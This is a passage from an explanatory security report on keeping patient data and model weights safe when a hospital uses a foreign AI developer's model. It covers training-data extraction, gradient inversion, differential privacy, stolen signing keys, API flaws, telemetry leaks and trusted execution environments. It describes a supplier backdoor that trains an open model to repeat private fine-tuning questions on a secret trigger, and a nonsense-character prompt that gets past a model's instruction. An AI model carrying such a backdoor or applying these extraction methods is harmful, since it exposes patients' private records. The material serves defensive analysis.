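| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between runs, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Their developers have also released newer models since. Most of the team's experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text. Harry Potter is also an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. A model is much less likely to reproduce in full a discharge letter that appears once in its training data.

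### Extraction after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model can make it reveal text from its earlier training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest copied passages exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce passages from books by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little effect.

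The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less certain. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37. The summaries may also reveal some of the wording, and each excerpt had 100 chances to produce a match. Cooper says the paper lacks control tests. A version of the paper describes two, which compare the books with unrelated ones, but neither seems to check whether a summary reveals the wording of its own excerpt.

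The paper's breakdown supports part of this criticism. When the training and test authors differed, matches of five or more words covered 49% of the average book, but only 5.6% of those covered words, or roughly 3% of the book, were in passages of over 50 words. For *Coraline* on GPT-4o, however, such passages covered 69% of the book. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text.

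Personal details can be recovered in the same way. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on names and email addresses from the bankrupt energy company Enron, then on other text until the models gave fewer correct addresses. An attacker who had the resulting model but no real addresses used it to generate guesses, then fine-tuned it on its most confident ones. The share of target addresses that the model gave correctly rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison it rose from 42% to 63%, while a matched model that had not been trained on the targets did not improve.

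The largest of these models had 4 billion weights. Email addresses can often be guessed from names, and the attack worked much less well on random pairings, so patient numbers would probably be safer than email addresses. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model and calculate token probabilities, and a partner that holds the weights can do both.

A foreign developer might even recover data that the hospital never sent abroad. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, describe an attack by the supplier of an open model:

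1. Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it to obey a secret instruction to repeat a question from its training data that starts with a given word.
2. The hospital downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own machines with private questions and answers.
3. The supplier queries the hospital's finished model with the secret instruction, and the model now repeats the hospital's questions.

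In realistic conditions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word. When the supplier knew the questions' opening words, the share rose to 94.9%. The attack works only if the supplier can query the finished model, so a model that only the hospital's staff can reach is much safer than a public one.

The attack depends on the hospital's software training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which Zhang and colleagues say is the default in several common tools. Training only on the answers should make the attack much harder, though the model could still memorise them.

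### What a gradient gives away

Federated learning lets two sites train a shared model while each keeps its records on site. Each site runs the model on its own data and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. The sites exchange gradients, average them and update the model.

The gradient still carries information about the letters, because the right change to a weight depends on the input that the weight multiplied. If a layer multiplies an input x by its weights W, and e measures how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs, then

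gradient for W = e xᵀ

If x = (3, 1) and e = (2, −1), the gradient has the rows (6, 2) and (−3, −1), both multiples of x. Anyone who sees the gradient therefore learns the input x up to scale. In a language model's first layer, the inputs come from a fixed list with one entry per token, so the partner can look up which token fits.

With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of such products and the inputs mix. Every row is then a combination of the true inputs, which still rules out most of the vocabulary as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs. (A batch is the set of examples behind one gradient.)

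In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that an attacker could recover the data by adjusting random data until its gradient matches the real one, the same kind of search that ActInv later used on activations. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes the general problem as

B = the batch that minimises D(∇L(B), ∇L(B*))

where B* is the private batch, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and D is a measure of distance. The 2019 attack recovered part of the training text of BERT, an early language model, according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025).

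Newer attacks work on larger models and batches. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed film reviews of up to 512 tokens from gradients of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. With 16 reviews in a batch, the reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 32 for the best earlier method. The attack still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. It also worked when a site trained for several steps and sent only the total change in the weights. A partner can get much the same information by subtracting one checkpoint from another, although recovery would be harder if there were many training steps between them.

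Medical scans may be even easier to recover than letters. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) report in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that an attacker who only watches a training run that no one has tampered with can recover 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128.

A site can add random noise to its gradient before sending it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this protects the training text, using the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model and 16-token pieces of Wikipedia. The table gives the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, where 100 is a perfect match.

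| Pieces in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Noise and larger batches protect the text much better together than separately. The hospital could probably add more noise, since fine-tuning accuracy in a separate test barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01. Kalikman and colleagues didn't run their attack with noise between 0.001 and 0.01, which might protect the text with little loss of accuracy.

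None of these text experiments used a model with more than 8 billion weights. Two data centres training a frontier model together would average over far more text at each step, so the results provide little evidence about them. The experiments are much closer to the case of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few letters at a time.

### Differential privacy

Testing noise against known attacks doesn't show how it would hold up against a better one. Differential privacy sets a limit that applies to every attack. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

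P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε, the hospital would get nearly the same model whether or not a particular letter was in the file. δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each of 10,000 letters with probability 1 in 10,000 would meet the definition with δ = 0.0001 and still leak one letter on average.

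The usual way to train a model privately changes how each step uses the gradients:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each letter.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This is called clipping.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the number of letters in the batch and update the weights.

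Clipping limits how much one letter can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size. Software adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to calculate ε for the whole run.

Since e¹ is about 2.7 and e⁸ is about 2,981, the two values of ε make very different promises. Leaving δ aside, these are the most that one letter's presence can change:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the letter was in the file | Up to 2.7 times higher | Up to 2,981 times higher |
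| Attacker who was 50% sure | At most 73% sure | At most 99.97% sure |
| Attacker who was 1% sure | At most 2.7% sure | At most 97% sure |
| Output with a one-in-a-million chance without the letter | At most 2.7 in a million | At most 0.3% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee alone still allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data. Real attacks usually fall well short of that limit, so training at ε = 8 can still help, but the hospital would again be relying on experiments. The limit also applies to a single record, so if a model is trained at ε = 1 per letter, a patient with eight letters in the file has only the protection of ε = 8, unless the software clips the combined contribution of that patient's letters.

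The loss of accuracy from differential privacy depends heavily on the task. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) reports that a small network trained to read handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate without differential privacy, 97% at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Language models seem to lose more. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, at an ε of at most 2, and judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy couldn't protect the questions from the secret-instruction attack without making the model substantially less useful.

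The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the partner runs the training, it reads the letters before any noise is added, so the guarantee protects only against people who see the results. If the hospital clips and adds noise on its own machines, the guarantee covers everything the hospital sends.

### Other defences

**Secure aggregation** hides each site's update inside a total. Suppose one hospital's number is 5 and another's is 7, and they secretly agree on the random number 100. The first sends 105 and the second sends −93. The partner adds them and gets 12 without learning either original number. This works well with hundreds of hospitals, but on a link with only two sites, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The total is also still a gradient, and the attacks on batches of 128 show that text can be recovered from a gradient that combines many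 examples.

**Deduplication** removes repeated text before training, because models memorise repeated passages more readily. Hospital staff often copy paragraphs from one letter to the next, so the hospital should deduplicate its data even though this may not help much. Nasr and colleagues found that 0.55% of the output from the larger of two Pythia models was memorised text, compared with 0.60% for a version trained on deduplicated data. The deduplicated version went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which reintroduced some repetition.

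**Output filters** block answers that match protected text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, they lowered some of Gemini's scores. Instructing the model not to reproduce text is a weaker protection. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a Llama 2 model not to give famous quotes, but a few nonsense characters in the prompt made it give one. Filters also need a reference to compare answers with, so the partner may store another copy of the letters, or fingerprints of them. Filters don't protect against a partner that runs the weights without them.

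**Marker records** are invented records that the hospital plants in its data to reveal misuse. The simplest is a fictional patient whose email address appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, someone has used the file. If the hospital puts a different fictional patient in each partner's copy, it can also tell whose copy was used.

A marker can also show that someone trained a model on the file. The hospital writes 1,000 versions of a fictional letter, each with a different random code, and plants one of them at random. A model that wasn't trained on the file would give the planted version a higher probability than any of the other 999 only 1 time in 1,000. Cooper and colleagues use the same calculation to test for memorisation. The hospital would need the suspect model's probabilities, which most commercial APIs no longer return for text that the customer supplies. A negative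 result wouldn't clear the partner, because a model may not memorise a letter it was trained on only once.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, with noise added by the hospital | Updates, checkpoints and the model's answers, up to the limit set by ε | Uploaded files and retrieval indexes |
| Differential privacy, with noise added by the partner | The model's answers to other customers | Everything the partner can read during training |
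| Secure aggregation | One site's update among many | Totals, two-site links, files, checkpoints, indexes and answers |
| Deduplication | Some repeated passages in the model's answers | Files, updates and indexes; most memorised text |
| Output filters | Answers that pass through the API | Files, updates, checkpoints and indexes |
| Marker records | Nothing directly, but they can reveal misuse | All of these |

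The hospital can avoid most of these problems by keeping the letters and the index on its own machines and fine-tuning there, but only if the model's developer is willing to share the weights. The model could still repeat letters to anyone who can query it, so the hospital would also have to let only its own staff use it or train it with differential privacy, which would make it less accurate.

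## Shared credentials, management access and telemetry

A hospital that keeps its letters on its own machines still has to decide who can log in to them. Administrators need the control plane to install updates, replace failed drives and restart servers. From there, a 200-byte command to copy a disk can duplicate the developer's 1 TB of weights without going through the customer API.

| Administrator's command | What it exposes | What it bypasses |
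|---|---|---|
| Take a snapshot of a running server | Prompts, answers and keys in memory | Encryption on disk and in transit |
| Copy a disk and attach it to another server | Weights, logs and stored files | The API's permission checks and rate limits |
| Change a network rule | Anything the server can send | An egress cap that exists only in software |
| Issue a new credential | Everything the new account may read | Existing users' passwords and security keys |
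| Turn off logging | Nothing by itself | Detection of all the other commands |

Encrypting the disks doesn't help if the same administrator can use the decryption key.

On a hybrid link, people on both sides usually have some of these powers. The developer's engineers in A maintain the serving software in B, and the partner's staff maintain the machines it runs on. Keeping two sets of accounts is tedious, so companies often set up one side to accept logins from the other.

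### From a login in A to a command in B

The login crosses the border as an access token, a short signed text that has nothing to do with the tokens a language model reads. Suppose an engineer in A needs to restart a server in B:

1. The engineer logs in to the developer's identity system in A.
2. The identity system writes an access token and signs it with a private key that nobody else should have.
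3. The engineer's software sends the token to the management API in B, along with the command to restart the server.
4. The API checks the signature with the matching public key, which the identity system publishes.
5. The API checks that the token comes from A, is meant for this API, hasn't expired, and covers the customer whose server the engineer wants to restart.
6. The API looks up what this engineer may do. If restarting servers is on the list, it carries out the command.

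The token might contain:

```
issuer:    login.developer-a.example
user:      engineer-27
audience:  admin.site-b.example
customer:  millbrook-hospital
expires:   18:00
```

Once the API in B has the public key, it can make all these checks without contacting A. That makes logins fast, but the API will accept any token with a valid signature, whoever wrote it. If the developer fires the engineer at noon, the token keeps working until six. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

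### A stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers read American officials' email using forged tokens. Microsoft's mail service accepted the tokens as genuine because the hackers had signed them with a private key that Microsoft created in 2016, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes the group, Storm-0558, as affiliated with China.

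The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft published its consumer and business keys in one list and hadn't properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. The key therefore opened essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The hackers got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

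Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a large outage linked to the process. The key was still valid two years later.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence.

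Microsoft revoked the key, replaced its other signing keys and corrected the faulty check. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. On a hybrid link, someone who stole a key in A could use it to log in to servers in B without breaking into B, and the login would look ordinary in B's logs.

### A token that worked for every customer

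Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, keeps each customer organisation in a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025 a security researcher found that a token from one tenant could give access to almost any other. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, received the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to an alert from ADGM (2025), Abu Dhabi's international financial centre.

The researcher's account, *One Token to rule them all*, explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. Entra ID signed an Actor token for a service such as Exchange, which then put it inside an unsigned token that named the user. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing tenants, didn't check that both tokens named the same tenant. The researcher requested an Actor token in a test tenant, put a different tenant's identifier in the outer token, and could act as that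 tenant's most powerful administrator.

An attacker also needed the internal number of one user in the target tenant. Microsoft issued these numbers in sequence, so guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a faster way, because an organisation's directory stores the number of anyone it invites from another tenant. An attacker could use that number to get into the guest's home tenant, read the numbers of the guests there, and repeat the process in their home tenants. Companies that share a hybrid link have good reason to give guest accounts to each other's staff.

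Actor tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. They bypassed the customer's device and location rules. An intruder could have read the directory without leaving any record in the victim's tenant, but changing something would usually have left an odd log entry, with an administrator's login name next to the display name of Exchange.

Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal telemetry, but customers can't rule out that an intruder read their data without changing it. Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after the report, and in August it blocked the method the researcher had used to get Actor tokens for the old interface. National clouds, which Microsoft runs separately for some governments, have their own signing keys, so they were probably safe from an attack that started in the public cloud. The researcher had no access to a national cloud and couldn't test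 this.

### One identity for two systems

Many organisations keep some mailboxes on their own Exchange servers and others in Microsoft's cloud. The local servers logged in to the cloud under the same identity as Microsoft's cloud mail service, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Server Security Changes for Hybrid Deployments* (2025). An attacker who had taken over a local server could therefore gain privileges in the cloud "without leaving easily detectable and auditable trace", in the words of an advisory quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Tells Hybrid Exchange Customers to Get Going with Dedicated Hybrid Connectivity* (2025).

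This flaw, CVE-2025-53786, has a severity score of 8.0 in *Microsoft Exchange Server Hybrid Deployment Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), its entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. The score is lower than the Entra ID score partly because the attacker must already be an administrator of the local server. But the flaw could also affect organisations that had stopped using the link, because the certificate that the set-up program had uploaded to the shared identity stayed there until someone removed it.

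The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when Microsoft disclosed the flaw in August 2025. This is only mildly reassuring because an attack would leave few traces.

Microsoft released the fix in April as part of a "non-security" update and described it as a general improvement. It did not announce until 6 August that the change closed a vulnerability. The next day, in *ED 25-02*, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to do three things by 9 a.m. on Monday, 11 August: disconnect outdated servers, install the update and give their local servers a separate identity.

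Microsoft scheduled a permanent block on the shared identity for the end of October 2025, according to its *Dedicated Hybrid App* (2025). The new identity initially kept broad permissions. Customers had until October 2026 to switch to narrower ones, and Microsoft released the necessary update in May 2026.

### Support engineers and their escorts

A vendor's engineers may be able to reach sensitive systems without exploiting a software flaw. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department doesn't let foreigners handle its sensitive data, so Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands.

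An engineer in China filed a ticket and met an escort on a video call. The engineer described the task and sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the government's system. One contractor had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these interactions a month. It advertised the escort job at $18 an hour and up. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were listed as "nice to have".

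The escorts typed commands for the engineers but often couldn't judge what the commands would do. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. Federal guidelines for maintenance on government premises require escorts to be technically qualified as well as cleared.

The systems held unclassified data that directly supports military operations. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, whose users include parts of the Justice and Treasury departments.

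Nobody has shown that an engineer misused the arrangement. Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customer data and that an internal review called Lockbox screened requests. A former vice president called the remaining risk minimal because audit logs could reveal problems, but that works only if someone who understands the logged commands reads them.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work after ProPublica's first report. Microsoft had said it disclosed the escort system to the government, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers. ProPublica reported that the department later banned vendors from using staff in China for this work and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. As described, the ban still allows engineers in other countries to do the work.

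The hospital in B would be in much the same position if the developer's engineers fixed its servers from A. A local technician could watch every session and still not know whether a command was repairing the model or copying patient files.

### Ordinary faults in an API

An API can also leak data to people who have a genuine token and no special powers. Suppose the hospital's software asks the partner's site for a finished letter:

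```
GET /v1/letters/48213
Authorization: Bearer millbrook-token
```

The site replies:

```
{
  "id": 48213,
  "status": "finished",
  "text": "Dear Dr Shah, ...",
  "debug": {
    "prompt": "Anna Novak, 54, HIV positive, ...",
    "server": "gpu-17, version 3.2.1"
  }
}
```

If the hospital's software requests letter 48214 and receives it even though it belongs to another hospital, the API has checked which customer sent the request but not whether that customer may see the letter. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls this broken object level authorization. It is first on OWASP's 2023 list of ten API risks, as reproduced by Palo Alto Networks. According to Axway, that list was still the latest edition at the start of 2026.

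Numbering letters in sequence makes the fault easy to exploit. At ten requests a second, a customer could collect 10,000 letters in 17 minutes, and their total size would be too small for an egress cap to stop them.

An API can leak information even when it refuses a request, as Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) point out in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (SP 800-228, updated in March 2026). If the API replies "permission denied" for letters that exist and "not found" for those that don't, an outsider can work out which numbers are in use. Giving the same reply in both cases avoids this.

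The debug field in the reply is a separate fault. The hospital is allowed to see the letter, but the debug field also shows it the original prompt and details of the partner's server. A programmer probably added the field during testing and forgot to remove it. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* explains that OWASP used to list such excess data separately, but in 2023 combined it with the problem of customers changing fields they shouldn't. In both cases, the API checks access to the record but not to each field.

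The "v1" in the address is a version number, and companies commonly forget to shut down old versions. When the partner releases version 2 of its API with better checks, it may leave version 1 running for customers who haven't switched. Years later, nobody may remember that the old addresses still work. Chandramouli and Butcher also warn about APIs that staff create for testing and never submit for security review. They say most organisations have gaps in their inventories of APIs. Two companies that share a link may have more gaps than one, because each can assume that the other keeps the inventory.

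Automated jobs are another weak point on a hybrid link. A nightly job that collects usage figures from every customer runs without a human user, so programmers may write an exception that lets it skip the usual user check. Anyone who can impersonate the job can then skip the check too. NIST's guide recommends giving such a job its own account with limited permissions, so that the API can apply the same checks to every caller.

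### What leaves in logs and crash reports

Telemetry can carry the same data out without anyone requesting it. When a program fails, it may save a crash dump, a copy of its memory that engineers use to find the fault. On an inference server, the dump can include patients' prompts, unfinished answers and the keys in use. The model's weights normally sit in the AI chips' own memory, but software often loads them through the server's main memory first, so a full dump could also contain part of the model.

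Metrics look safer because they are only counts. But engineers attach labels to them so that they can see which customer has a problem, as in this example:

```
requests_total{customer="millbrook-hiv-clinic", user="novak"} 3
```

If "novak" is a patient using the clinic's chatbot, this line reveals her HIV status to anyone who can open the monitoring page. Web addresses can also reveal patient data, because servers usually log them in full, including any patient's name that a programmer has put in a search address.

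A support bundle is an archive of recent logs, settings and error reports that an administrator sends to the vendor when something breaks. Settings files often contain passwords. The administrator usually makes the bundle during an outage, when few people would read through thousands of lines before sending it. If the developer in A supplies the software, the bundle goes to A.

The best-known example of a secret leaking through a crash dump may not have happened. In September 2023 Microsoft said that Storm-0558 had most probably found the signing key in a dump from 2021. It said staff had moved the dump from an isolated network to an internet-connected one, where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft later found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. It did confirm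 that its procedures had once allowed staff to move dumps out of the isolated network.

The State Department detected the same intrusion through a log, which shows why the hospital can't simply turn telemetry off. The Board recommends that cloud companies give customers a free record of all access to their data, including the company's own access, and keep that record for at least six months. The record needs to show who opened which letter and when, but can omit the letter's text.

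### Safeguards along the path of a request

Every request starts with a login, so the hospital and the developer have to decide whose identity system to trust. If the site in B has its own system and signing keys, a key stolen in A won't work there. But the developer's engineers will then need separate accounts in B, and the developer will have to close both accounts when someone leaves. The partner shouldn't run the new system alone, because it could issue itself an account that reads the weights. It would be safer for the developer to control logins to the weights and for the hospital to control logins to patient files.

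Access tokens should expire within minutes. A thief who steals a 24-hour token at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. The identity system can also bind a token to one client by including a fingerprint of the client's public key in the token. The client signs each request with the matching private key, so a thief can't use the token without that key.

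Binding would not have stopped Storm-0558, because someone with the identity system's signing key can create a token bound to any client. The Board therefore also recommends replacing signing keys automatically, for example monthly, and using separate keys for different customers. Google records most of the tokens it issues in a database, which lets it reject forgeries. The Board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system can't use this method. A site in B that accepts logins from A would have the same problem.

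The next check limits what the person can do after logging in. An engineer who restarts servers doesn't need to take snapshots, copy disks or create accounts. The site can require a second person at a different company to approve those commands. The partner's technicians can still remove a disk by hand, so the developer may want the disk's decryption key released only to software that the hardware has verified.

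A gateway between the site and the outside world can then check each request and reply against a schema, which lists the allowed fields and what each may contain. For the letter, the schema might allow a number, one of three status words and up to 20,000 characters of text. The gateway would remove the debug field even if the programmers forgot to. An API that isn't on the gateway's list would be unreachable, as long as all traffic has to pass through the gateway.

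The schema doesn't show whether letter 48214 belongs to the hospital that requested it. Only the service that stores the letters has that information, so it has to check ownership itself. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend checking both the calling software and the user at every step inside the system, but many organisations check only at the gateway because requests arrive with so many kinds of credentials. The guide suggests that the gateway convert them all to one standard form that every service can check.

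Support sessions need stricter rules because the engineer often needs wider access than usual. The hospital can require a ticket that states the problem and the planned commands, and issue a credential that works only for that session. A reviewer who understands the commands should approve them and be able to end the session. If the engineer first tests the repair on a copy of the system that holds invented patient records, the reviewer can see what the commands do before they run on the real one. Erickson said an escort provides "a recording and a witness", but the hospital can use the recording only if its contract gives it access.

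Qualified reviewers cost more than $18 an hour, and waiting for one prolongs an outage. A hospital may have to allow emergency access without approval and review the session afterwards. It should count how often staff use this emergency route, since they tend to use it more once they learn it is faster.

For telemetry, a short list of permitted fields is safer than a filter that looks for forbidden ones. A list that permits only the time, the error code and the server number will leave out the "novak" label. The site can replace customers' names with random codes, although a customer whose requests arrive only during one clinic's opening hours may still be recognisable. Crash dumps and support bundles should stay in B until someone there has checked them. The developer's engineers will sometimes have to ask for more detail, which makes repairs slower.

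### Running without the vendor

The hospital can go further and use a site with no connection to the developer. Logins, keys, licences and monitoring all stay in B, and updates arrive on a drive that local staff check before installing anything. Nobody in A can run a command or receive a crash report. This protects the hospital from the developer, but it does much less to protect the developer's weights from the partner, which still has the machines.

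Security fixes take longer to reach a disconnected site. Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw for all its customers in three days, with no work on their part. The Exchange flaw had to be fixed on each customer's servers, and some agencies still hadn't done it almost four months after the update came out. A disconnected site has to install every fix on its own servers in this way. If it imports updates once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average before anyone can begin testing it. The delay matters less than on a connected site because attackers can't reach the servers from the internet, but a dishonest employee or an infected laptop inside the hospital could still exploit the flaw.

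The site also needs local experts. Erickson told ProPublica that when a cloud service itself fails, only the people who work on it know how to fix it. Indy Crowley, who negotiated the escort arrangement for Microsoft, said that hiring Americans to maintain the government's cloud would have been prohibitively expensive. Microsoft had an interest in that conclusion, but a single hospital would find such staff even harder to afford than the Pentagon would.

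The site also loses some features. It can't send overflow requests to A, and the model can't search the web or use tools that run elsewhere. Doctors get a new version of the model only when someone delivers another terabyte of weights. Much simpler software loses functions too. Exchange customers who don't complete Microsoft's changes can no longer see whether colleagues on the other side of the link are free for a meeting.

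The developer can't look for distillation at a disconnected site or cut off an abusive account there. It may respond by offering the site only an older model or by charging more.

SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that the right degree of control depends on the workload and on the consequences of losing control. A hospital could use a disconnected site to run the model that reads patient files, and an ordinary foreign API to answer questions about public medical guidelines. It could also connect the site for one supervised hour a week to collect updates. That would shorten the average wait for a fix to three and a half days, but the developer's engineers could make repairs only during that hour.

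## Hardware isolation and keys released only to verified software

Even at a disconnected site, the weights are still on the partner's machines. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to keep them unreadable there. The developer ships its weights encrypted, and the partner's machine gets the key only after proving which software will use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this confidential inference.

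### What the hardware does

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server into virtual machines, which share the hardware but behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory, which lets an administrator take a snapshot of a virtual machine while it is running.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks this access. In AMD's version, described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine, and the chip uses that key to encrypt everything the virtual machine writes to memory. The key never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor sees only encrypted data, though it can still pause or delete the virtual machine. Intel's equivalent is TDX. Intel plans to phase out SGX, an older product that protects a single program, in favour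 of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

Encryption doesn't tell the developer which software is running inside, so the chip also provides attestation. At launch, the security processor measures the software by computing its hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then signs a report with a key derived from fuses that AMD set in the factory, and anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates. A simplified report might look like this:

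```
processor:     AMD EPYC, firmware version 27
measurement:   9f3c 71d0 ... e1a8
debug mode:    off
public key:    created by this software at launch
signature:     made with this chip's own key
```

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program with a back door gets a valid report too.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the developer's weights would reach the partner's site like this:

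1. In country A, the developer encrypts the weights with a key K and sends the result to the partner's disks in B.
2. The partner's server starts the TEE, and the hardware measures the software in it.
3. That software creates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key, P, in the attestation report.
4. The developer's key service checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs.
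5. If they match, the key service encrypts K with P and sends it to the TEE.
6. The TEE recovers K, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The partner handles two encrypted items and can open neither:

on its disks: Enc(K, weights)

on its network: Enc(P, K)

The developer should log every release of K. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer of a particularly risky model could also keep the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

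A prompt can take a similar route. The hospital's gateway requests an attestation report from the TEE, checks it, and encrypts the prompt with the public key in the report. The partner's network and host software pass along text they can't decrypt. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the gateway.

The AI company Cohere sells a service that works this way. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither the cloud provider nor Cohere's support staff can read prompts or answers. An observer can still see the timing and size of messages and which model the customer uses, so the attacks on encrypted traffic remain possible.

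In a weaker arrangement, the partner's front-end server decrypts the prompt and passes it to the trusted execution environment. This protects the model's weights but not patients' data, so a hospital should ask where the encryption ends. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an account of early research, two servers handle readable prompts. One turns the text into tokens, and the other runs the model. The post describes protections only for the second, although it calls the first equally important.

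### Why one check isn't enough

Suppose the developer writes the serving program so that it copies every prompt to a log the developer can read. The developer's key service finds the expected measurement and releases K, as the developer intended, but patient files are leaving B. Only the hospital, or an auditor it trusts, has a reason to reject this program.

A program could also keep prompts private but send out the model's weights on command. It would satisfy the hospital, but the developer should refuse it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) therefore recommends that both sides verify the TEE before the model provider's key or the user's data enters it.

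Both checks are useful only if both sides know what the approved program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect the source code. They keep the program generic, so it can load any model and contains no secrets of its own.

Even when the source code is published, someone who controls the build system, which turns that code into the program that runs, can add a back door that appears nowhere in the source. A reproducible build lets each party compile the code itself and confirm that it gets exactly the same program. Every stage must be reproducible, including packaging, and the parties still depend on the same third-party compilers and libraries.

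Frequent updates make joint approval tedious because every change produces a new measurement. In Anthropic's design, a small loader that rarely changes handles the decrypted data, while most of the serving software stays outside the loader and can change freely. The loader accepts any accelerator program signed by Anthropic's build server, and the signature means that several engineers have reviewed the program. This is convenient for Anthropic, but a hospital that verified the loader would still rely on Anthropic's review of those programs.

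Ghosn and colleagues instead put one protected compartment inside another. The inner one hides the developer's weights and software from the hospital. The hospital controls the outer one, which prevents the developer's software from sending prompts elsewhere. Their prototype ran a language model only 2% slower than ordinary Linux did.

Both sides also have to remove old versions from their lists. If the developer finds a flaw in version 3 and releases version 4, the partner could still start version 3, get a genuine report for it and exploit the flaw once the key arrives.

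### Bringing accelerators inside the boundary

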